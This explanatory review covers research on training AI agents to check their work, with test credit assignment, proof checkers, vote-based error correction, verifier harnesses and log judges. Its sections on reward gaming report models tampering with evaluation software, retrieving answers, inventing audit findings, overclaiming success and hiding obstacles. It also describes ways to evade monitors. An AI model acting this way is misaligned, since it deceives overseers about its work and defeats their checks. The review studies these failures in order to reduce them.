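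The second part of the method assigns credit within the run. A test consists of assertions, such as "this function must return 4". When a test catches a wrong version, the software splits the credit evenly among the assertions that failed. Suppose that assertions A and B both catch the first wrong version, only B catches the second and only C catches the third. If the three versions count equally, A gets a sixth of the credit, B a half and C a third. In successful attempts, training then gives the text of each assertion extra reinforcement in proportion to its credit. An assertion that catches nothing gets no extra reinforcement, and one that catches the same wrong versions as another gets less than it would alone.

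Mohsin and colleagues trained the same starting model with several versions of the reward, keeping the problems and the amount of training the same. First-attempt success is the share of the 270 evaluation problems that the model solves on its first try. Precision is the share of correct fixes among those that pass the model's tests.

| Reward | First-attempt success | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
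| Correct fixes only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct fixes, plus one score for the test | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full reward, with credit for each assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full reward, credit spread evenly over assertions | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| Full reward, credit shuffled among assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Full reward, without the wrong versions | 38.1% | 29.5% |

Rewarding correct fixes produced more of them but barely improved precision. Most of the gain in precision came from scoring the tests, and crediting the right assertions added more. Shuffling that credit did more harm than leaving it out, so its placement mattered as well as its amount. Without the wrong versions, the software could judge a test only by whether it agreed with the agent's own work, and the model solved fewer problems than it did with no reward for testing.

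The absolute differences in first-attempt success are small. With the full reward, the model solved about nine more problems than with the reward for correctness alone, and only about four more than with evenly spread credit. The differences in precision are much larger and are stronger evidence.

The 41.7% precision is low mainly because few of the fixes were correct to begin with. Every version of the model judged the same set of fixes. After the full training, the model's tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong fixes, up from 73.0%, and accepted 80% of the right ones, up from 72%. Those rates give a precision of 41.7% only if about one fix in ten was correct. If half had been correct, the same tests would have had a precision of 86%.

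The detection rate rose from 73% to 87%, and false alarms fell from 28% to 20%. Training on correctness alone raised the detection rate to 78%, about a third of the full gain, so rewarding results taught the model something about checking. Much of this improvement doesn't show up in precision.

Training had little room to raise how often the model ran tests, because the original model already did so after its fix in 92% of attempts. But at least half of the original model's tests contained no assertions, while the median test after training had 11. A test with no assertions can catch only a crash, but it still looks like a check in the log, so a reader who counted test runs would have rated the original model as careful.

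To see how much the better tests contributed, Mohsin and colleagues combined the original model, before any of their training, with the trained model's tests, its fixes, or both. The original model solved 31.9% of the problems on its own, 36.5% with the trained model's tests, 38.5% with its fixes, and 43.0% with both. Better tests therefore account for roughly four tenths of the improvement, and better fixes for the rest.

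### Teaching agents to check their own mistakes

Demonstrations can also teach a model to check its work, but it matters whose mistakes they contain. A student model usually learns by imitating complete runs by a stronger teacher. These runs show the teacher finding and repairing its own mistakes, which may be quite unlike the student's.

Luo and colleagues let the student work until it had produced a complete solution, then handed the same session to the teacher with an instruction to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. They kept only the runs that ended in success and deleted the instruction. They then trained the student to imitate the teacher's part of each session, keeping the student's own part as context. The student thus learned to check and repair its solutions without being told to.

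On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, this raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 percentage points. The rates were also 4 to 9 points higher than after training the models to imitate the same number of complete teacher runs.

The gain probably came from better checks and repairs rather than from turning an instruction into a habit. The agents in the team's survey already checked nearly every finished solution, so checking more often could have added very little. But when an agent's own check found no fault, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

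### How agents can game a reward for checking

Rewarding carefulness requires a way to recognise it, and agents will learn to exploit the flaws in that method during training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every verifier is a stand-in for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. Tests of code check the final state of the files, so an agent can pass them by finding the answer online instead of finding the fault itself.

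The team reviewed how one of its models behaved during training. The model solved about 60% of the tasks overall. In the 4% of runs where it cheated by retrieving an existing solution, for instance from the project's records, it solved 72%. In the 8% where it cheated by tampering with the evaluation software, it solved only 41%. By the logic of the Price equation, a reward for passing the tests should encourage retrieval and discourage tampering, at least until the model gets better at tampering.

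The team then added a filter for badly designed tasks and a monitor that checked the whole run for such behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of all tasks, the model's apparent success rate fell from 69% to 61%, so someone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

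Mohsin and colleagues' reward may also have a loophole. It subtracts points when a test rejects a correct fix, to keep tests that always fail from scoring well. But by the published formula, a test that always fails would catch every wrong version and still score 1.25 for verification on a correct fix, while a useful test that caught six of eight wrong versions would score 0.75. The model evidently didn't learn to write such always-failing tests, since it accepted more correct fixes after training than before, but it might with longer training. A variant of the reward that also penalized individual assertions for rejecting correct fixes raised the acceptance of alternative correct fixes from 78% to 84%.

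Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for finding problems, it learned to exploit this reward by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. To fix this, they had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each one alone, and they included nothing wrong in half the training cases. The auditor then almost never raised a false alarm, and it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the study's overall measure. An agent trained to find faults in its own work would probably need faultless examples too, or it may learn to report faults that don't exist.

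Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. A model penalised for skipping checks, for example, might open every file but read only one line of each. The researchers instead confine what the model learns from detected runs to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments this also prevented cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, but they used only small models and simple monitors.

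### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI has tried to train models to report their work honestly. In April 2025, testers at the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code it had no way to run. According to the GPT-5 system card, published that August, OpenAI tried to discourage such claims by giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI reported that deceptive responses in typical ChatGPT traffic fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

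The problem persisted in GPT-5.6. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for it lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested disclosed the gap in only 6% of their incomplete reviews. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents that encountered broken tools, missing files or decoy sources concealed the obstacle and reported success.

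Training on impossible tasks may teach an agent only to admit that it could not do something, often after it has seen an error message. An agent that skips part of a file review it could have completed gets no error, so it has to notice the omission itself and admit it.

Rewarding an agent for admitting failure can also teach it to give up. Suppose half the training tasks are impossible, the agent can't tell which, and it solves 40% of the possible ones when it tries. It gets one point for each task it solves and one for each impossible task it declares impossible. It averages 0.2 points per task if it attempts everything and never admits failure, but 0.5 if it declares every task impossible. To avoid this, developers have to penalize the agent for declaring possible tasks impossible, or make sure it can find out whether a task is possible by working on it.

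### Do trained habits carry over to other work?

The improvements carry over fairly well to other coding tasks. Mohsin and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from 32.2% to 40.0% on projects not used in training. Success also rose from 24.2% to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, and from 15.7% to 20.2% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, the hardest of the set, the model solved no tasks before or after training.

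The tests also got better at catching unfamiliar kinds of mistake.

| Source of the wrong fixes | Rejected before reinforcement learning | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of alteration as in training | 80% | 91% |
| New kinds of alteration | 73% | 84% |
| Alterations by a model not used in training | 68% | 79% |
| Real mistakes by other coding agents | 62% | 74% |

The trained model's tests did worse on less familiar mistakes, but so did the untrained model's, and the gain from training stayed at 11 or 12 points. The model therefore learned more than how to spot the training software's alterations. Luo and colleagues report a more modest result. After learning from command-line tasks, their student models avoided the marked drop on SWE-bench Verified that came with imitating complete teacher runs.

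These are all programming tasks, so they don't show whether a model that learned to test code would also open every file in a review. The closest evidence comes from attempts to train good character, and it is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to almost nothing, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits.

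Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since their training on test-like examples also generalised poorly and they got better results by teaching the model reasons. If working habits behave the same way, rewarding an agent for running tests may teach it only to run tests. Teaching it why and when to check an assumption might do more, but nobody seems to have tried this for carefulness.

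Results can also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training and to other alignment benchmarks. The effects were much weaker with two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve. Truthfulness is also closer to honest reporting than to diligence, since an agent that skipped its checks can still report that truthfully.

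### An experiment to tell a habit from a skill

To show that training had created a habit, an experiment would have to measure how often the agent checks its work on tasks that the training didn't cover, with no instruction to check. It would also have to measure how well the agent checks when the software forces it to, as in the comparison of disposition with ability. Otherwise, researchers could mistake better checks for more frequent ones.

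Suppose researchers reward an agent for checking its assumptions in coding tasks, then have it process invoices. Each set of tasks contains 20 false assumptions. In some invoice runs, the agent has learned from documents like those of Højmark and colleagues that graders read only the final report. The invented numbers below show how many false assumptions the agent would catch, depending on what it had learned.

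| What the agent learned | Coding: unprompted / forced | Invoices: unprompted / forced | Invoices, unprompted, if only the report counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 9 / 14 | 9 / 14 | 9 |
| Better checks for code | 12 / 18 | 9 / 14 | 9 |
| A habit limited to coding | 14 / 14 | 9 / 14 | 9 |
| To check when a grader might look | 14 / 14 | 14 / 14 | 9 |
| A general habit of checking | 14 / 14 | 14 / 14 | 14 |

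A general habit would close the gap between unprompted and forced checking in both kinds of work, and it would persist even when the agent believed nobody read the log. A skill would instead raise the agent's score when it is forced to check. The researchers would also have to count needless checks, as in the earlier comparison, and train a second agent for as long on the same coding tasks, rewarding it only for correct results, to see whether any extra training has the same effect.

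The existing studies fill in only part of this table. Mohsin and colleagues required their model to write a test for every fix, so their measure of test quality, which rose, corresponds to the forced score for coding. They have already trained the two models needed for the comparison, one with the full reward and one rewarded only for correct fixes. An easy first test of whether the habit extends beyond code would be to give both models a few hundred documents to review and count the files each one opens.

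## How far can outside checks make up for careless steps?

In 2026, AI agents finished several jobs so long that their chance of success under p^N would have been almost zero. In September, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom Math's agents took 24 days to produce a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

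The agents almost certainly made many mistakes in that much work. But proofs and ported programs are unusually easy to check by machine, so mistakes can be caught before they reach the finished product.

### Why a proof checker stops errors from spreading

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. Agents can split a large theorem into thousands of smaller statements, prove them separately, and rely on any statement the checker has passed. When an agent makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the agent tries again. The checker raises both the checking rate c and the detection rate d to practically 1 in the earlier formula for the effective error rate, q(1 − cd), so almost no errors survive, however high the slip rate q is.

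Checks also help more when they come early. Suppose an agent slips on 3% of steps. If a perfect checker tests every step and the agent repeats the failed ones, 100 steps take about 103 attempts on average, and 1,000 steps take about 1,031. If the checker can judge only a finished run and the agent must start again after each failure, the agent needs about 21 full runs on average to complete 100 steps without an error, and about 17 trillion to complete 1,000. These figures assume that the agent can eventually get every step right, since a checker can't supply a correct step that the agent is unable to find.

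A proof checker can be stricter than expert readers. Axiom Math's project found errors in the published arguments for the classification, though most were minor.

But a checker verifies the statement it receives, which may not be the one people intended. If someone formalising Fermat's theorem accidentally gives it two contradictory conditions, the theorem becomes trivially true because no numbers satisfy both, and the checker accepts a very short proof. A person therefore still has to read the final statement, its definitions and any axioms the agents added. This is quick for Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. It takes longer for the classification, which relies on definitions of whole families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

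Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone chose to test. When developers port a program, the old version shows what the new one should do, and they can run the same tests on both. Even so, the new program may differ in a case that no test covers, or reproduce an old fault. A test result also applies only to the version tested, and Wang and colleagues point out that a team may release a slightly later one.

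### Voting over a million steps

Most tasks have no proof checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) relied instead on agreement between repeated answers. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

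The system treats each move as a separate task. A fresh copy of the model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and answers with the next move and the resulting position. It isn't given any earlier history, so past mistakes have little chance to influence its answer. The system keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next copy. It discards answers that are badly formatted or very long, because these often come with confused reasoning. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and k set to three, the system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

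To see why this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever its length. These are the odds that the right answer wins. The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore

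(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If p is 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 970,299 to 1, and a lead of four to about 96 million to 1. The next table shows the resulting chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
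| 99% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini made an error on roughly one move in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the winning answer is correct, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Because an accurate model usually gives the same answer three times in a row, the whole run cost only about three times as much as a single pass.

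The scheme needs a task that can be split into self-contained steps. In this puzzle, the position of the disks contains everything the next copy needs, the researchers supplied the strategy, and software can easily tell whether two answers match. But two correct repairs to a program will rarely be identical. Voting also becomes impractical when each piece of work is large. If each vote covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one sample in 23,000 would be entirely right.

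Voting also fails when the samples share an error. Suppose one position confuses the model so that it answers correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of eight selects it only 4% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse. A single such position among a million could make the run fail.

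Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, when the software accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those answers reduced the number of double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

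Shared errors are much more common in office work. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each task in five benchmarks ten times. The tasks included writing memos, completing spreadsheets and changing code. On the benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten Opus runs agreed on were wrong. Where the runs disagreed, at least one had the right answer 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Selecting the run most consistent with the others, the nearest equivalent of a vote, raised the average score across the five benchmarks by less than one point.

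VeriHarness uses agreement and disagreement between runs to decide what to look up. One copy of the model searches the source files for evidence to settle the points on which the runs differ. Another looks for evidence against the points on which they all agree, and for requirements they all missed. A third reads both sets of findings, picks the best run and plans corrections. These are all copies of the model that did the original work, and none has the correct answers.

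In the paper's worked example, two reports give a company's revenue as $100 million and a third gives it as $120 million. The version history shows that the lower figure came from an outdated draft. The source's metadata shows that the currency should be euros, which comparing the reports could not have revealed because all three used dollars.

Across the five benchmarks, this process raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 for Gemini and from 49.6 to 56.1 for Opus. About two thirds of the gain came from choosing a better run and the rest from correcting it. Always choosing the best run would have scored about 63 with either model, so the actual choices achieved a little under a third of the possible improvement. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing a run raised Opus's score by 6.1 points when the ten answers differed but only 0.6 when they were the same.

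The copy that challenged shared claims never rejected one that all ten runs had right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of these cases, it checked an intermediate result, found it correct and didn't examine the later step that contained the error. Removing the written instructions about typical faults lowered each model's average score by about two points. This suggests that a model can check its own kind of work better when told where such work usually goes wrong.

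### Checks before and after an action

Much simpler programs can check an action against the system it is about to change. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested one that checks, before a terminal command runs, whether the command is grammatical, whether the named tool is installed, and whether the tool's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, four fifths of them deliberately broken, it caught 95.8% of the broken ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. When it ignored one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7% and it caught just as many broken commands. Once the program has read a tool's help text, each check takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

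False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real run, where most commands are valid. If 20 commands in 1,000 were broken, this check would catch 19 of them and flag about 69 valid ones, so nearly four warnings in five would be wrong. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only if it is ungrammatical or names a missing tool, and only issuing a warning for a suspicious option. The two blocking tests caught half of the broken commands and never flagged a valid one.

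The study's results on file edits may matter more for long runs, because a misplaced edit often produces no error message. When an agent identified the lines to replace by number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit landed in the wrong place, silently corrupting 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never landed in the wrong place. They succeeded only 18% of the time when the file had changed, but the agent could see when they failed. Agents in the TRAVERSE study noticed their mistakes mainly when an error message appeared, so an edit format that makes mistakes visible could help agents catch more of them without any change to the model.

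None of these checks tests whether the agent should take the action. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, and only a rule limiting what the agent could delete would have stopped it.

A check after the action can reveal that a tool's response to the agent was wrong. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) gave three models the same tasks with and without a way to look up the true state of the system. In some cases a tool reported success when nothing had changed, or failure when the change had gone through. Over 144 matched pairs of runs, access to the true state reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing because it already reported such results cautiously. The same model gave misleading reports on 95% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, so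 a model that is cautious about tool responses can evidently still mislead users about files it hasn't read.

Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the results show what the lookup does when a tool misreports, not how often tools do so.

Sometimes an agent can't check whether a step worked unless the tool provides a way to. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection times out. The agent sees the same message whether or not the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the bill may remain unpaid. More careful reasoning can't resolve this, but the payment service can, by letting the agent look up the original request or by recognising a repeat and ignoring it. In Wang's experiments, such protections reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points.

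### Asking a model to read the log

When no program can test a result, developers often ask another model to judge the run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six models on the logs in TRAVERSE, in which people marked the first mistake. The best judge identified the exact step in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the faulty terminal runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best score was 63.2%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time on software and terminal runs, which could still save a person a lot of reading.

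The judges were also unreliable on the simpler question of whether a run contained any mistake. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the clean runs but caught only 32% of the faulty ones.

Training can make a model better at checking an agent's work. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge whether coding runs had succeeded, which raised its accuracy on 43,445 new runs from 57% to 78%. Approving every run would have scored 66%, because 66% of the runs were successful. The trained model still recognised only 64% of the failures. It may also do worse on other agents and harnesses, since all the runs came from one agent and harness.

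The TRAVERSE researchers trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters. They report that it located mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges and could still locate them in science runs, which its training had not included. Using Scout to choose among an agent's finished runs raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. When Gemini 3 Flash chose instead, success on Terminal-Bench was 80.9%, slightly worse than taking a single run.

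The Terminal-Bench result is promising but comes from only 89 tasks, so the improvement amounts to seven or eight more tasks solved. Most of Scout's training logs came from terminal tasks, which may explain the smaller gain on SWE-bench.

Choosing among finished runs is easier than correcting one in progress, because the judge only has to rank a good run above a bad one. But this works only if at least one run succeeded and the others can be discarded. An agent can discard extra versions of a program built in a test environment, but it can't take back emails it has already sent to a customer.

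### Which safeguards reach which errors

A safeguard can help only if it has access to the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly by multi-agent systems that answered research questions. A language model read each log and marked every type of safeguard that could have observed the error and acted on it, so one run could count towards several types.

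| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A written record of the goal and limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual state of the system | 43% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules about permitted actions | 32% |
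| Tests | 21% |

The independent judge ranks first because the evidence was usually available. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. A judge could still miss the error. If it recognised 64% of the failures it could reach, the rate Hu and Chong measured on coding runs, it would flag about 47% of all failures. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any task with a safeguard in place, so the shares are better read as upper limits on what each safeguard might catch. Tests would probably rank higher on coding tasks.

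Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. In a typical case, an agent in a loop changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

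The software around an agent can introduce its own errors. In 26 of 58 runs by one system in the source data, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. A developer who looked only at the agents' reasoning would have blamed the wrong component.

### Cost, delay and shared blind spots

How often to check depends on how much work a check takes. Suppose an agent slips on 3% of steps, a perfect check takes as much work as ten steps, and the agent redoes everything since the last check if it finds an error. Checking after every step then takes 11.3 steps of work for each step completed, mostly for the checks themselves. Checking every ten steps takes only 2.7, but the figure rises to 5.5 for every 50 steps and 23 for every 100 because the agent has to redo more work. There is little reason to limit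 a check that takes 2.5 milliseconds, but an investigation by another model is better saved for the end of a stage or for an action that the agent can't undo.

For VeriHarness, the repeated attempts cost more than the checking. Choosing among ten finished runs cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and corrections roughly tripled that. Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 runs, or nearly $4 each, so ten runs cost close to $40 on average. Checking also adds delay, which matters less for a report due tomorrow than for a customer waiting for an answer.

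Extra checks add less protection when they miss the same errors. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that two checks miss an error, both miss it with probability

P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁).

The agents in Luo and colleagues' study missed 39% of their own wrong solutions. If a second check also missed 39%, and its misses were independent of the agents', only 15% of wrong solutions would get past both. If it instead missed 80% of the wrong solutions the agents had missed, 31% would get past both, and the second check would add little. A checker's value therefore depends on how many of the agent's undetected errors it catches, which its overall accuracy may not show.

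Using a different model as the checker may not solve this if both models rely on the same faulty document. Wang and colleagues cite a study of systems that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the checkers used a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the checkers' votes blocked 7.4%.
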